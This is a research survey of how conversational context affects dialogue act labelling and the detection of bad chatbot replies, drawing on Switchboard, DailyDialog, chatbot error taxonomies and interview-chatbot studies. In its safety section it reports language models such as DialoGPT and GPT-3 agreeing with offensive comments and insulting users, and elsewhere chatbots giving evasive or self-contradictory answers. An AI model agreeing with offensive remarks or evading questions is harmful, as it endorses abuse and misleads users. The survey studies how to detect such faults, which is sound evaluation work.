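Bothe and colleagues trained their classifier on 1,115 Switchboard conversations and tested it on 19 others, using 42 labels. Its accuracy was 73.96% on single utterances, 76.57% with one preceding utterance and 77.34% with three, and adding a fourth made no difference. Accuracy rose by a similar amount for the networks in *Discourse-Wizard*, from 71.76% to 74.37% with two preceding utterances.

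Human annotators agree on only about 84% of Switchboard labels, so the three-point gain from context closed about a third of the gap between the utterance-only classifier and human agreement. Later classifiers closed the rest. Żelasko, Pappagari and Dehak (2021), in *What Helps Transformers Recognize Conversational Structure?*, cite one from 2020 with an accuracy of 85%. These absolute scores are now mostly of historical interest because they predate the use of prompted language models as labellers, but the paired comparisons are still informative about the labels.

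The way a classifier receives context can matter more than the amount. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos (2015), in *The Influence of Context on Dialog Act Recognition*, used a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that here worked mainly from counts of words and word pairs. Its accuracy on single Switchboard segments was 73.69%. They then tried three ways of adding context:

- Mixing in the words of the preceding segment, without marking where they came from, cut accuracy to 57.72%. With five preceding segments it fell to 40.54%, because the words of the current segment were lost among the others.
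- Marking each word with its distance from the current segment raised accuracy to 74.92% with one preceding segment. More segments brought it down again.
- Supplying the act labels of the three preceding segments, instead of their words, raised accuracy to 79.06%.

The last figure is optimistic because people had assigned those labels. In a separate test on half the corpus, hand-assigned labels added about five points, but labels predicted by another classifier added only two. So a small gain from context may only mean that the classifier used the context badly.

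Context can matter a great deal when a person is talking to a machine that asks narrow questions. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh, after converting the labels to ISO functions. Their classifier was right about 77% of the time using the callers' words alone, and adding the system's preceding prompt raised accuracy by more than ten points. A place name is an answer after "Where do you want to go?", but when one caller replied "OAKLAND" to "Leaving from OAKLAND. Is this correct?", it amounted to a confirmation. The prompts were unusually reliable clues because they came from fixed templates.

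The gain was smaller for free-ranging conversations with an Alexa Prize chatbot. In *Contextual Dialogue Act Classification for Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, a support vector machine's accuracy rose from 65.73% to 68.70% when it received three turns of context and information about what the chatbot had suggested. The paper's neural classifier, CDAC, reached 73.25% with context. Training it first on Switchboard and then fine-tuning it on the Alexa conversations raised its accuracy to 75.34%.

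The paper also reports an 8% improvement on Switchboard, but this compares CDAC with a different model from 2000, so it doesn't measure what context contributed. The paper gives no figure for CDAC without context.

### The labels that gain most

Overall accuracy changes little when a classifier gets much better or worse at rare labels. Yes-answers make up only about 1% of Switchboard, so a classifier that went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right would gain only about one percentage point of accuracy. Macro F1 is more sensitive to such changes because it averages the F1 scores for each label, giving rare labels the same weight as common ones.

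Żelasko and colleagues compared a neural network that processed one speaker's turn at a time with a version that processed long stretches of conversation. Both versions divided the turns into segments and labeled each segment. Macro F1 on Switchboard rose from 46.24% to 58.17% with the added context. The overall error rate, which counts a segment as wrong if its label or its boundaries are wrong, fell only from 31.85% to 30.21%.

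The labels below were among those that gained most.

| Label | Segments in the test set | Error rate, one turn at a time | Error rate with surrounding conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-answer | 73 | 100% | 17.8% |
| Open question | 16 | 100% | 25.0% |
| Repeating the other speaker's phrase | 21 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Wh-question | 56 | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Conventional closing | 84 | 65.5% | 10.7% |
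| Acknowledging a response | 28 | 89.3% | 35.7% |

Some of these gains clearly come from information outside the turn. The one-turn network mostly mistook yes-answers for backchannels, the same mistake as with "Yeah". Nobody can tell that a phrase is a repetition without seeing what it repeats.

Wh-questions are more puzzling, since they usually contain a word such as "what" or "where" and a person would rarely need context to recognise one. The 91% error rate probably reflects a weakness in the network more than any difficulty with the label. The one-turn network never correctly recognised 24 of the 42 labels, many of them rare, while the other version missed only four entirely. Processing longer stretches of text may have helped the network learn rare labels in general, apart from any help it gave with ambiguous words.

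The six labels in the table account for about 180 fewer errors, but the total fell by only about 75, which suggests that the network with more context did worse on some other labels. When Żelasko and colleagues weighted errors by the number of words in each segment, the error rate rose slightly with more context, from 34.67% to 35.90%. Even with context, the most common confusion was between statements of opinion and other statements. Context would greatly help an evaluator who wants to find unanswered questions, but it might not help one who wants to count opinions.

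### How a coarse label set can hide the effect

Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding*, present apparent evidence against the importance of context. They studied DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short everyday conversations with four act labels: inform, question, directive and commissive. They write that these labels are "primarily driven by sentence type". If so, a classifier should be able to assign most of them from the utterance alone.

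In one experiment, researchers took each utterance near the one being labelled and attached an unrelated utterance with the same act label. This slightly improved the classifier's performance. They suggested that two questions in a row are an even clearer signal than one, but did not test this explanation directly.

Their main results show that sentence type predicts the label fairly well, but context still helps. A classifier that saw only the utterance had a macro F1 of 72.07%, and adding the surrounding conversation raised it to 79.12%. The gain was about as large when they used a stronger language model to process each utterance.

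Even with four labels, some distinctions depend on what the previous speaker said. "Yes" gives information after a question, but commits the speaker to something after a request. When Ghosal and colleagues removed the other speaker's turns from the context, macro F1 fell to 74.50%. Removing the same speaker's other turns made little difference (78.69%). One would expect this pattern from adjacency pairs.

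Merging labels can still make context seem less useful than it is. Suppose a classifier labels 100 utterances without context and mistakes 10 answers for plain statements, and that context would correct all 10. If a researcher then merges answers and statements into one label, as Mezza and colleagues did, those 10 labels become correct without context. The measured gain from context disappears because the labels no longer distinguish answers from statements.

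Ribeiro and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Sridhar, Bangalore and Narayanan (2009) used the same method with different label sets and added either the three preceding segments or the three following segments as context. Map Task is a collection of conversations about following a route.

| Data | Labels | Accuracy without context | With earlier segments | With later segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
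| Switchboard, transcribed by people | 42 | 70.4% | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| Switchboard, transcribed by people | 7 | 82.5% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Switchboard, transcribed by software | 42 | 55.1% | 59.7% | 56.1% |
| Switchboard, transcribed by software | 7 | 69.9% | 73.9% | 70.7% |
| Map Task, transcribed by people | 12 | 66.6% | 72.5% | 67.4% |

On accurate Switchboard transcripts, reducing the labels from 42 to 7 cut the benefit of using earlier segments from 5.6 points to 0.6. But on Map Task, which has only 12 labels, earlier segments still added 5.9 points. The benefit also depends on whether the labels separate acts that people perform with the same words.

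Context can also help more when the transcript contains errors. With seven labels, it added 4 points when software had transcribed the speech, presumably because it made up for misheard words. When Ghosal and colleagues misspelled a few words in each utterance they were testing, the utterance-only classifier lost about nine points of macro F1, while the one with context lost about four. Tests that use clean text and broad labels may therefore make context seem unimportant, even though it would matter a good deal for a voice assistant.

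Labels defined as responses should show a larger effect, and there is some evidence that they do. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier on 11 English dialogues from the DialogBank, which has ISO labels. Its accuracy on Task-dimension functions was 65.79% without context, 77.68% with the Task label of the preceding segment and 83.08% with those of the preceding five. This is a much bigger gain than on Switchboard. But the sample was small, and the classifier received hand-assigned labels for the earlier segments. When it received their words instead, the gain was under four points.

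### What the classifier takes from the context

A classifier can use context without considering what the conversation is about. To test this, Ghosal and colleagues used utterances from unrelated conversations to replace up to five utterances on each side of the one being labelled. Macro F1 fell only from 79.46% to 77.72% when the replacements had the same act labels as the originals, but to 60.11% when they had different ones.

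The classifier apparently relied on the order of acts, for example that an answer tends to follow a question, and very little on whether the answer was relevant to the question. This works well for choosing among inform, question, directive and commissive. It is a serious limitation for judging replies, because when a user asks about opening hours and gets an answer about parking, the sequence is still a question followed by an answer.

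A classifier that has learned that answers usually follow questions may label an evasive statement as an answer because it follows a question, which could hide the agent's failure to answer. The Stanford team built its separate question detector because of a similar problem. An evaluator should check a context-using classifier on replies that break the usual pattern, since overall accuracy depends mostly on replies that follow it.

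### Earlier turns and later turns

In Sridhar and colleagues' results, adding later segments never improves the score by more than about a point, and in most rows of their table earlier segments add far more. Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern on DailyDialog. In one set of their tests, a classifier given the full conversation had a macro F1 of 79.46%, compared with 78.42% when it was trained and tested without later turns and 73.13% without earlier turns.

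Bothe and colleagues used only earlier utterances because a chatbot has to interpret its user before it knows what comes next. CDAC also uses only earlier utterances. Żelasko and colleagues used both earlier and later utterances, so their results cannot show how much the earlier ones alone contributed.

Someone evaluating a finished transcript can read the turns before and after an utterance, and occasionally needs the later ones to label it. In Switchboard, a speaker interrupted by an "uh-huh" often finishes the sentence in their next turn, so an annotator who stops reading at the interruption sees only part of the act.

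But the next turn also shows how the user reacted, and this can change what an annotator is judging. Suppose a chatbot recommends a comedy to a user who asked for one, and the user replies that they can't stand the lead actor. The recommendation was relevant to the request but turned out not to be useful. An annotator who has seen the reply may find it hard to ignore when judging the recommendation.

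### What people choose when they see more or less

Far fewer experiments have varied how much context people see. Gravano, Benus and colleagues (2007), in *On the role of context and prosody in the interpretation of 'okay'*, studied how listeners distinguish three functions of the word "okay". Contextual cues predicted the function better than the sound of the word did. How the speaker's pitch moved at the end of the word also mattered, whether or not contextual cues were available. The study covers only one ambiguous word, so we can't infer from it what share of labels would change across a whole conversation.

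Better evidence exists on how context affects ratings of quality. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowd workers rate one of the recommender's replies from each of 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Some workers saw only the current turn, some also saw part of the earlier conversation, and some saw all of it. Three workers rated each reply in each condition. For relevance, they judged whether a recommended film matched the user's request. When rating usefulness, they also saw the user's next turn, and they chose between very useful, somewhat useful and not useful.

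Workers who saw less context gave more positive ratings. If a user asks for "something similar" and the rater cannot see the original request, the rater has no evidence that the recommendation is wrong. In this experiment, raters tended to assume in such cases that it was right. These are ratings rather than dialogue acts, but a context-defined label such as "relevant answer" requires the same kind of judgement. Annotators who see too little of the conversation will probably apply that label to some bad replies.

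Siro and colleagues also measured agreement between the workers. In another condition, workers saw the current turn and the first message in which the user asked for a film or stated a preference.

| What the workers saw | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Current turn only | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
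| Current turn and the user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as workers saw more of the conversation, but agreement on usefulness fell when they saw all of it. Sometimes the recommender suggested a film that the user had already mentioned or seen, and the user then said they would watch it. Workers who knew the whole history had to weigh the redundant recommendation against the user's pleased response, and they reached different conclusions. Workers without the history agreed more, partly because they saw the pleased response but didn't know the recommendation was redundant.

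Annotators can therefore agree more often without being more accurate. Two annotators who see only the word "Yeah" might both label it a backchannel, and both would be wrong if the speaker was answering a question. Agreement shows that annotators apply the labels consistently to what they can see, which may not be enough to choose the right label.

The condition with the user's first request illustrates the same point. It had the highest agreement and spared workers from reading the whole conversation, but Siro and colleagues caution that the usefulness ratings workers agreed on may not always have been the most accurate. Relying on the first request also suits this collection because users tend to want the same kind of film throughout. It would work less well if they changed their minds halfway. Summaries written by GPT-4 were another possible shortcut, but agreement was lower (0.60 for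 relevance and 0.63 for usefulness), and workers complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions.

The amount of context changed the ratings in Siro and colleagues' experiment. Relevance ratings given with no earlier conversation matched those given with all of it in 61% of cases, compared with only 15% for usefulness ratings. Some of that difference comes from usefulness having three possible ratings instead of two, but three equally common ratings chosen at random would match about a third of the time. The extra context therefore seems to have pushed the usefulness ratings in a consistent direction, which fits the finding that workers with less context were more generous. The experiment cannot establish which condition produced the most accurate ratings, because it included no ratings from the people who originally asked for the films.

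This complicates comparisons of chatbots across studies. If one study shows its annotators a single turn and another shows them the entire conversation, the first study's chatbot may score higher only because the annotators couldn't see its mistakes. Siro and colleagues advise particular care when comparing a system's performance on datasets that crowd workers labelled under different conditions.

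## Which bad replies look like good ones when each utterance is labelled alone?

When each utterance is labelled alone, a chatbot's true and false claims get the same label, because both are statements. These labels also miss faults that depend on something said earlier, such as an otherwise sensible question that the user has already answered. Sorting faults by how much a judge must see to notice them is one way to find out how much a label can reveal.

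Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, classified the errors of a Japanese text chatbot. They collected 1,146 conversations, and annotators marked about 40% of the chatbot's replies as definite or possible breakdowns, meaning replies after which it would be hard to continue the conversation smoothly. The researchers then grouped the errors behind the breakdowns into four levels. To test the grouping, three annotators each assigned one error type to every reply in a sample of 580.

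| Level | What the judge must see | Example | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance | The reply alone | "I am good at raining." | 12.6% |
| Response | The user's preceding turn | The user is into video games, and the chatbot asks, "Do you stay away from video games?" | 51.1% |
| Context | Earlier turns | The chatbot says it is nice to shop alone, and later that it is fun to shop with somebody | 29.9% |
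| Environment | Something outside the conversation | "It's good to have a disease." | 6.3% |

The annotators checked each reply at the utterance level first and moved to a wider level only if they found no fault. Even so, only about an eighth of the labels marked faults visible in the reply itself.

Act labels would miss most of these too. "I am good at raining" makes no sense, but it is still a statement. Schemes such as MIDAS do have a label for gibberish, but uninterpretable replies accounted for less than 2% of the error labels.

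The annotators often disagreed about an error's level. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40, and just over half of the disagreements were between the response and context levels. For the 16 finer error types, kappa was only 0.24. Many of these types came from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which say that cooperative speakers say enough, tell the truth, stay relevant and express themselves clearly. A reply on the wrong subject can break several maxims at once, and the annotators had to choose one. Some took such a reply to mean that the chatbot had not understood the user, while others called it irrelevant.

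*Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) replaced the 16 types with 17 new ones. It kept four levels, renamed the last one "society", and divided each level into errors of form and errors of content. At the response level, a chatbot makes an error of form when it fails to complete an adjacency pair because it ignores a question, request, proposal or greeting. For example, one chatbot said "Hello" to a user who was leaving. An error of content is a reply that has the right form but lacks the substance the user wanted, such as "Yes" in answer to "Do you have favorite sweets?"

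On 599 replies, agreement between two experts rose from a kappa of 0.19 with the old types to 0.57 with the new ones, and agreement among ten crowd workers rose from 0.21 to 0.49. Annotators now chose "ignore question" for many replies that had previously been labelled "non-understanding" or "unclear intention". To apply that label, an annotator only has to compare the reply with the question, without guessing what the chatbot understood. *ChatChecker* (2025), a framework for testing dialogue systems, still uses the 2021 types.

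### What the preceding act adds

Some response-level faults appear as a mismatch between two acts, as when the interview chatbot treated the answer "dance" as a request. An invented example shows how much the preceding act can help. Suppose people have rated 100 chatbot replies as good or bad, and the only act labels are "statement" and "question". Of the 60 statements, 42 are good, and of the 40 questions, 28 are good, so the rate is 70% for both. An evaluator who knows only the label can do no better than guess "good" every time, which is correct for 70 of the 100 replies.

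The picture changes when the evaluator also knows what the user did just before.

| User's act | Chatbot's reply | Good | Bad | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Statement | 35 | 5 | Good | 35 |
| Statement | Statement | 7 | 13 | Bad | 13 |
| Question | Question | 2 | 10 | Bad | 10 |
| Statement | Question | 26 | 2 | Good | 26 |
| Total | | 70 | 30 | | 84 |

The best guess in each row is the more common rating, and these guesses are right 84% of the time. This means guessing "good" if the reply's act differs from the user's and "bad" if it is the same. The chatbot does well when it answers questions or asks about what the user has said, but badly when it responds to a question with another question or to a statement with another statement.

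The user's act alone doesn't help predict whether a reply is good, and neither does the reply's act alone. After a question, 37 of 52 replies are good (71%), and after a statement, 33 of 48 are good (69%), so the best guess is "good" every time. Only the combination of the two acts helps. The rule flags 32 replies as bad, and 23 of them are, so its F1 for bad replies is 0.74. It would probably do a little worse on new replies, because the evaluator derived it from the same 100 replies used to test it. Scores based on act transitions extend the idea to longer lists of acts.

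Nine of the 16 remaining errors are false alarms, in which the rule flags a good reply. Seven of these are statements that follow statements, and might include "I'm sorry to hear that" after a user mentions losing a job. The other two are questions that follow questions, such as "Which branch?" when a visitor asks about a library's opening hours. More specific act labels, such as separate ones for sympathy and for requests for clarification, could fix many of these errors by letting the evaluator stop treating such replies as bad.

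The other seven errors are bad replies that the rule misses, and more specific labels would help much less with these. Five are statements after questions, and two are questions after statements. In each case the chatbot performed a suitable kind of act, so something else must be wrong with the reply. The statement might be about the wrong subject, contradict an earlier turn or be false. The question might be one the user has already answered. To catch these errors, the evaluator needs the words of the conversation and sometimes facts from outside it.

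### Faults that leave the order of acts intact

The table below gives five examples of such faults. The question about the brother comes from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023), the remark about violence from *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021), and the other three from the 2021 taxonomy of Higashinaka and colleagues.

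| Fault | Example | Utterance-only label | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a different question | Asked "What do you eat?", the chatbot says "I like sports." | Statement of opinion | The words of the preceding question |
| Needless repetition | The user has mentioned having a younger brother, and the chatbot later asks, "Are you older than your brother?" | Yes/no question | The full history |
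| Self-contradiction | The chatbot says it has just joined a company. Asked what kind of job it has, it says "I'm a house wife." | Statement | The full history |
| Agreement with an offensive remark | The user applauds someone for using violence, and the chatbot says, "I agree, I would like to see this happen." | Agreement | The words of the preceding remark, and a view of what is offensive |
| False statement | The chatbot calls Bob Dylan a member of the Beatles | Statement | Outside knowledge |

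Adding the label of the preceding act does not expose any of the five bad replies. "I like sports" is a statement after a question, which is the normal order. More detailed question labels would sometimes help, for example by showing that "yes" does not answer a "where" question. But labelling a question as a "what" question does not show that it was about food, so "I like sports" would still look like a good reply.

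The full history also has to include the words. Act labels for the whole conversation about the job would show a chatbot making statements and answering questions. They wouldn't show that two of the statements contradict each other, because ordinary act labels don't record what a statement claims.

Repetition is harder to judge because people often repeat things for good reason. Finch, Paek and Choi therefore exclude repetition that serves as emphasis, acknowledgement, clarification or elaboration. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) give a less obvious example, in which one person promises to bring some documents and another asks for confirmation. They count the question as unnecessary repetition, but under the ISO scheme it could be a check question, and a useful one if the documents matter.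 An act label can help separate purposeful repetition from needless repetition in such cases.

The level assigned to a false statement depends on what counts as context. Higashinaka and colleagues put it at the utterance level because a judge can notice it without reading any other turn. But a judge who knows nothing about the Beatles will miss a false statement about them, however much of the conversation they read.

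### How well people agree on the faults

A fault that act labels don't capture needs another label, which is useful only if people can apply it consistently. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, turned many of the faults in the 2021 taxonomy into yes/no labels for single replies. Their method, ABC-Eval, has 16 labels. They tried these on 400 conversations, averaging about 30 turns each, with four chatbots.

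"Topic switch" marks any reply that introduces a new topic, which isn't necessarily a fault, while "irrelevant" marks a reply that interrupts the current topic with unrelated information.

In an early trial, annotators had to keep track of four to nine labels at once. Agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement. After the researchers split the work into tasks with one to four related labels, alpha rose to 0.49. Some of that gain came from a change of annotators, but alpha also rose from 0.39 to 0.50 among those with graduate-level education. The researchers later added practice conversations with feedback, and admitted only annotators who made few mistakes on the last one.

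Finch, Paek and Choi report agreement on 1,634 replies that two people labelled independently. Their figures cover the nine labels most informative about quality, eight of which mark faults. The F1 scores below treat one person's labels as the reference for the other's. The kappas are approximate conversions from the published figures and assume that both people used each label equally often.

| Fault | What the judge needs | Replies with the label | F1 | Kappa (approximate) |
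|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring what the user just said | Preceding turn | 10% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Lack of empathy | Usually the preceding turn | 14% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Irrelevant information | Recent turns | 16% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Needless repetition | Full history | 8% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Contradicting itself | Full history | 6% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Contradicting or misremembering the user | Full history | 9% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
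| Contradicting common knowledge | Everyday knowledge | 20% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Incorrect fact | Encyclopaedic or expert knowledge | 7% | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Agreement between annotators depends on more than how much context they need. They agree most on incorrect facts, probably because they can look these up and find a definite answer. They agree least on self-contradictions. To notice one, they have to remember a remark that may be many turns old, then decide whether the two claims are really incompatible. For example, someone can enjoy both shopping alone and shopping with a friend.

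Checking facts takes time. ABC-Eval's annotators received $1.96 per conversation for the two labels about facts and $0.63 for judging whether replies were understandable, at rates based on how long each task took.

The researchers also compared the labels with ratings from the people who had talked to the chatbots. Contradictions of common knowledge were among the strongest predictors of how people rated a conversation, and irrelevant replies and contradictions of earlier turns also mattered. Labels for factual knowledge, including factual errors, predicted the ratings poorly, possibly because users did not notice the errors. If so, a false statement may affect neither the act label nor the user's rating, and only outside checking would find it.

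### Agreement with an offensive remark

When a chatbot agrees with something offensive, its act label is correct and provides part of the evidence that the reply is bad. "I think so" is harmless after most remarks but not after a racist generalisation. Sun and colleagues built DiaSafety, a collection of about 11,500 pairs of a remark and a reply that looks safe by itself. In context, 45% of the replies are unsafe. These include agreement with toxic remarks, veiled insults, biased opinions, unqualified medical advice and responses that ignore a risk to the user's health. For example, "Aren't you?" becomes an insult after "You are totally a troll."

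To find toxic agreement, where a reply agrees with an offensive remark, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise agreement and acknowledgement, using the Switchboard labels and some hand-picked examples. It was right on 93% of the replies that people checked. An evaluator who knows that the preceding remark was offensive can therefore identify the bad reply from its ordinary act label, without a separate label defined by context.

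They then trained classifiers to detect each kind of unsafe reply, with and without the user's remark. Including the remark raised F1 from 63.0% to 85.2% for insults and from 80.9% to 94.5% for toxic agreement. The score for toxic agreement without context is surprisingly high, probably because the researchers had used agreement to find the unsafe replies, so a classifier could do well just by recognising agreement. In ordinary conversations, where most agreement is harmless, such a classifier would raise many false alarms.

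Existing safety tools did badly on this collection. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, had an F1 of just 11.5% for unsafe replies when it received the reply alone. This score is a poor guide to its usual performance, because the researchers had removed replies that were offensive by themselves. But its F1 was still only 57.7% when it also received the user's remark, compared with 48.1% for random guessing. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to toxic language in some of the users' remarks. A tool that reacts to such language may also wrongly flag a chatbot for objecting to the remark.

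People find these judgements difficult too. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether each comment in 2,000 Reddit threads agreed with the ones before it, disagreed or was neutral. Pairs of workers chose the same label 85% of the time, but most comments were neutral, so workers would often have matched by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22.

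Baheti and colleagues combined the judgements of five workers and found that people agreed in 42% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of their replies to safe ones. They suggest that people who disagree may prefer not to respond. When the language models DialoGPT and GPT-3 added replies to the threads, they were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. These models date from 2019 and 2020, so their rates do not describe current assistants.

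The DialoGPT results show the limits of checking words alone. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data, but the model still insulted people in clean language and agreed with others who were being offensive. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity.

Context can also make an offensive-looking sentence acceptable. *ModelCitizens* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write two settings for each of 2,520 statements about social groups: a hostile discussion that includes the statement, and one where someone might quote it as a common misconception or ask why people say it. A detector that reads only the statement has to give both cases the same label, so it could penalise a chatbot for quoting a prejudice to correct it.

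### How the mix of faults has changed

The usefulness of the preceding act depends on which mistakes a chatbot makes. Higashinaka and colleagues compared three older chatbots with two that used newer neural networks. Ignored questions made up between 18% and 24% of the error labels for the older chatbots, but only 1% and 4% for the newer ones. Self-contradictions made up at most 2% of the labels for the older chatbots, compared with 27% and 12% for the newer ones. False information was also common in the newer ones, at 30% and 18%, although one of the older chatbots had an even higher share. The results for the newer chatbots come from only ten conversations each, but they suggest that once a chatbot reliably answers questions, more of its errors will be in the content of its answers.

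The chatbots in the ABC-Eval study fit this pattern. Fewer than 1% of their replies were hard to understand, while about 15 to 20% contradicted common knowledge. About 10% ignored what the user had just said, so it was still worth checking replies against the preceding turn.

Kamoi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 to continue real meetings and debates for 30 turns, writing every participant's part. They counted ten kinds of behaviour, including evasive answers, repetition, contradictions and factual errors. With ordinary instructions, the models produced far fewer of these than the people in the original conversations did. This does not give an error rate for assistants, because writing every part of a discussion is a different task from answering a user.

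The counts, made by another language model, o4-mini, are also more trustworthy for some faults than for others. Across 36 conversations that people also checked, its counts of evasive answers correlated with theirs at 0.66, though it found more than twice as many. For contradictions, the correlation was 0.04. The human annotators also agreed little with one another on contradictions, with a correlation of 0.21, and they found only about six in 1,080 turns.

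## How does a taxonomy work when its labels are defined by context?

An annotator can label a chatbot's reply as ignoring a question only after reading the question. Higashinaka and colleagues used such context-dependent labels to list a chatbot's errors. Han and colleagues built them into the dialogue acts, for users as well as chatbots. In their scheme, "I like blue most" is an irrelevant response when the chatbot has asked about hobbies, but it would be a relevant answer to a question about colours. An ordinary scheme would probably label it a statement in both cases.

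Their material came from interview chatbots, which ask people open questions for purposes such as research and recruitment. These ran on Juji, a commercial platform for building chatbots without programming. Interviews suit this kind of study because most repeat one pattern, in which the chatbot asks a question, the user answers, and the chatbot responds.

Between February and July 2021, 2,155 people, mostly university students and their families, had 5,342 conversations with these chatbots. Each conversation was about one of four topics: the user's hobbies, their work, their strongest qualities as a friend, or a time when they didn't know if they would make it. Two dialogue researchers rated all 8,987 chatbot replies as appropriate, neutral or inappropriate. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.795, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Han and colleagues do not define the three ratings,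 so it is unclear whether, for example, a bare "Okay" after a sad story counts as neutral or inappropriate.

One expert read 100 randomly chosen conversations on each topic, wrote down what every utterance did in its context, and grouped similar acts together, without starting from an existing list. This produced 12 acts for users and 14 for chatbots. No second person coded the same conversations, so it is unknown whether another expert would have come up with the same labels or applied them in the same way.

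### Acts that come in pairs

Many of the chatbot acts are each meant to handle one particular user act. The examples below are Han and colleagues' own, and some may not come from real transcripts.

| User act | Example | Chatbot act that deals with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant answer | "I lost my dog when I was eight." | Relevant response | "I'm sorry you had to go through that." |
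| Excuse | "This is personal.", when asked about the worst parts of their childhood | Handling an excuse | "I understand. We'll continue then." |
| Request | "Tell me a joke." | Handling a request | A joke about a maths book |
| Command | "I want to skip the current questions." | Handling a command | "That's okay. Let's move on then." |
| Complaint | "You didn't listen. I just answered it." | Handling a complaint | "Sorry, I must have missed it." |
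| Gibberish | "blea blahe" | Handling gibberish | "Sorry I didn't understand. Please use English." |

A command here is an instruction about the interview itself, while a request asks the chatbot for something else. Excuses have their own label because a user who dodges a question has responded without answering, and the chatbot should not treat the response as an answer or simply ask again.

The definitions of the chatbot acts depend on context in two different ways. "Handling a request" describes the kind of user turn the reply would suit. A chatbot can perform this act when nobody has requested anything, in which case the label is correct but the reply is bad. "Relevant response" applies only when the reply is in fact relevant.

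The scheme has an act for irrelevant responses from users but not from chatbots. If a chatbot replies to the story about the dog with a remark about football, the annotator has to label the reply "other" or find a handling act that it resembles. The scheme relies on most bad replies showing up as a mismatch between two acts.

Each utterance gets only one label, which is a common problem when a turn does two things. The example of an irrelevant question is a user who says they like swimming and then asks what the chatbot can do. The first half is a good answer about hobbies. If an annotator labels the whole turn as an irrelevant question, a chatbot that responds warmly to the comment about swimming will appear to have responded to the wrong thing.

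### From transcript to rating

Han and colleagues wanted a program that would find bad replies without anyone having to label acts by hand. It works in four steps:

1. An existing classifier gives each user utterance a Switchboard label.
2. Hand-written rules convert that label into one of the 12 user acts.
3. The program describes each chatbot reply by its words, its act, the acts around it and its position in the conversation.
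4. A random forest uses this description to predict whether people would rate the reply appropriate, neutral or inappropriate.

The first step uses the classifier that Raheja and Tetreault trained on telephone conversations in *Dialogue Act Classification with Context-Aware Self-Attention* (2019). It takes the earlier conversation into account and matches the Switchboard annotators' labels 82.9% of the time, close to the rate at which people agree with one another. It has 43 labels, while most researchers count 42. *Local Contextual Attention with Hierarchical Structure for Dialogue Act Recognition* (2020) explains that the extra label marks the rest of an utterance that the other speaker interrupted. This label rarely applies when people type.

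Its accuracy on typed interviews is unknown, but it could well be much lower, since Yu and Yu's Switchboard-trained classifier was wrong more than half the time on people talking to a machine. Some errors would be harmless, such as confusing an opinion with a plain statement when the second step turns both into "relevant answer".

The second step, in which rules convert Switchboard labels into user acts, is harder to understand. "My future is the most terrifying" is a relevant answer to a question about fears, and "I like blue most" is an irrelevant answer to one about hobbies, but Switchboard labels both as statements. A rule based only on that label must convert both into the same user act. To separate them, the rule would also need the words of the question and the answer, but Han and colleagues do not list the rules or mention any test of relevance. An expert wrote the rules from the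 same 400 conversations that produced the acts. The paper does not report how often the rules chose the right act, on those conversations or any others.

Han and colleagues describe automatic labelling only for the users' utterances. They may have obtained the chatbots' acts from Juji's software, which presumably records why it produced each reply, but the paper doesn't explain this.

For the third step they borrow a theory from Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner, who divided the structure of a conversation into its language, the speakers' intentions and the shifting focus of their attention. The linguistic features are the individual words in the interview topic and in the chatbot's reply, ignoring their order. The intentional features are the acts of the reply, of the user turns just before and after it, and of all the earlier and later utterances on each side. The attentional features are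 pairs of user and chatbot acts, plus the position of the reply. These are a crude substitute for attention, because two conversations about completely different subjects can have the same act pairs in the same positions. They therefore don't show whether the chatbot has kept to the subject.

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, which differ because each learns from a different random sample of the data. Each tree reaches a rating through a series of simple tests, such as whether the user's turn is a relevant answer and then whether the reply handles a request. Han and colleagues used 500 trees, with up to 45 tests on a path.

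### The "dance" example

In the paper's main example, a chatbot asks about hobbies, the user answers "dance", and the chatbot replies that it has no feet. Under the scheme, "dance" is a relevant answer, but the chatbot's reply handles it as a request. The chatbot then asks the hobby question again, which is labeled "repeat", defined as repeating an utterance after failing to understand the user's answer.

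The program flagged the sequence as possibly inappropriate with 91.2% confidence. Its explanation for the designer was that the chatbot had taken "dance" for a request and repeated its question because it had not registered an answer.

The explanation comes from comparing the acts. It can describe the chatbot's mistake correctly even if the forest flagged the reply for another reason. The forest also took the reply's words as input, and if people had rated other replies containing "feet" as inappropriate, that word alone might have been enough to flag this one.

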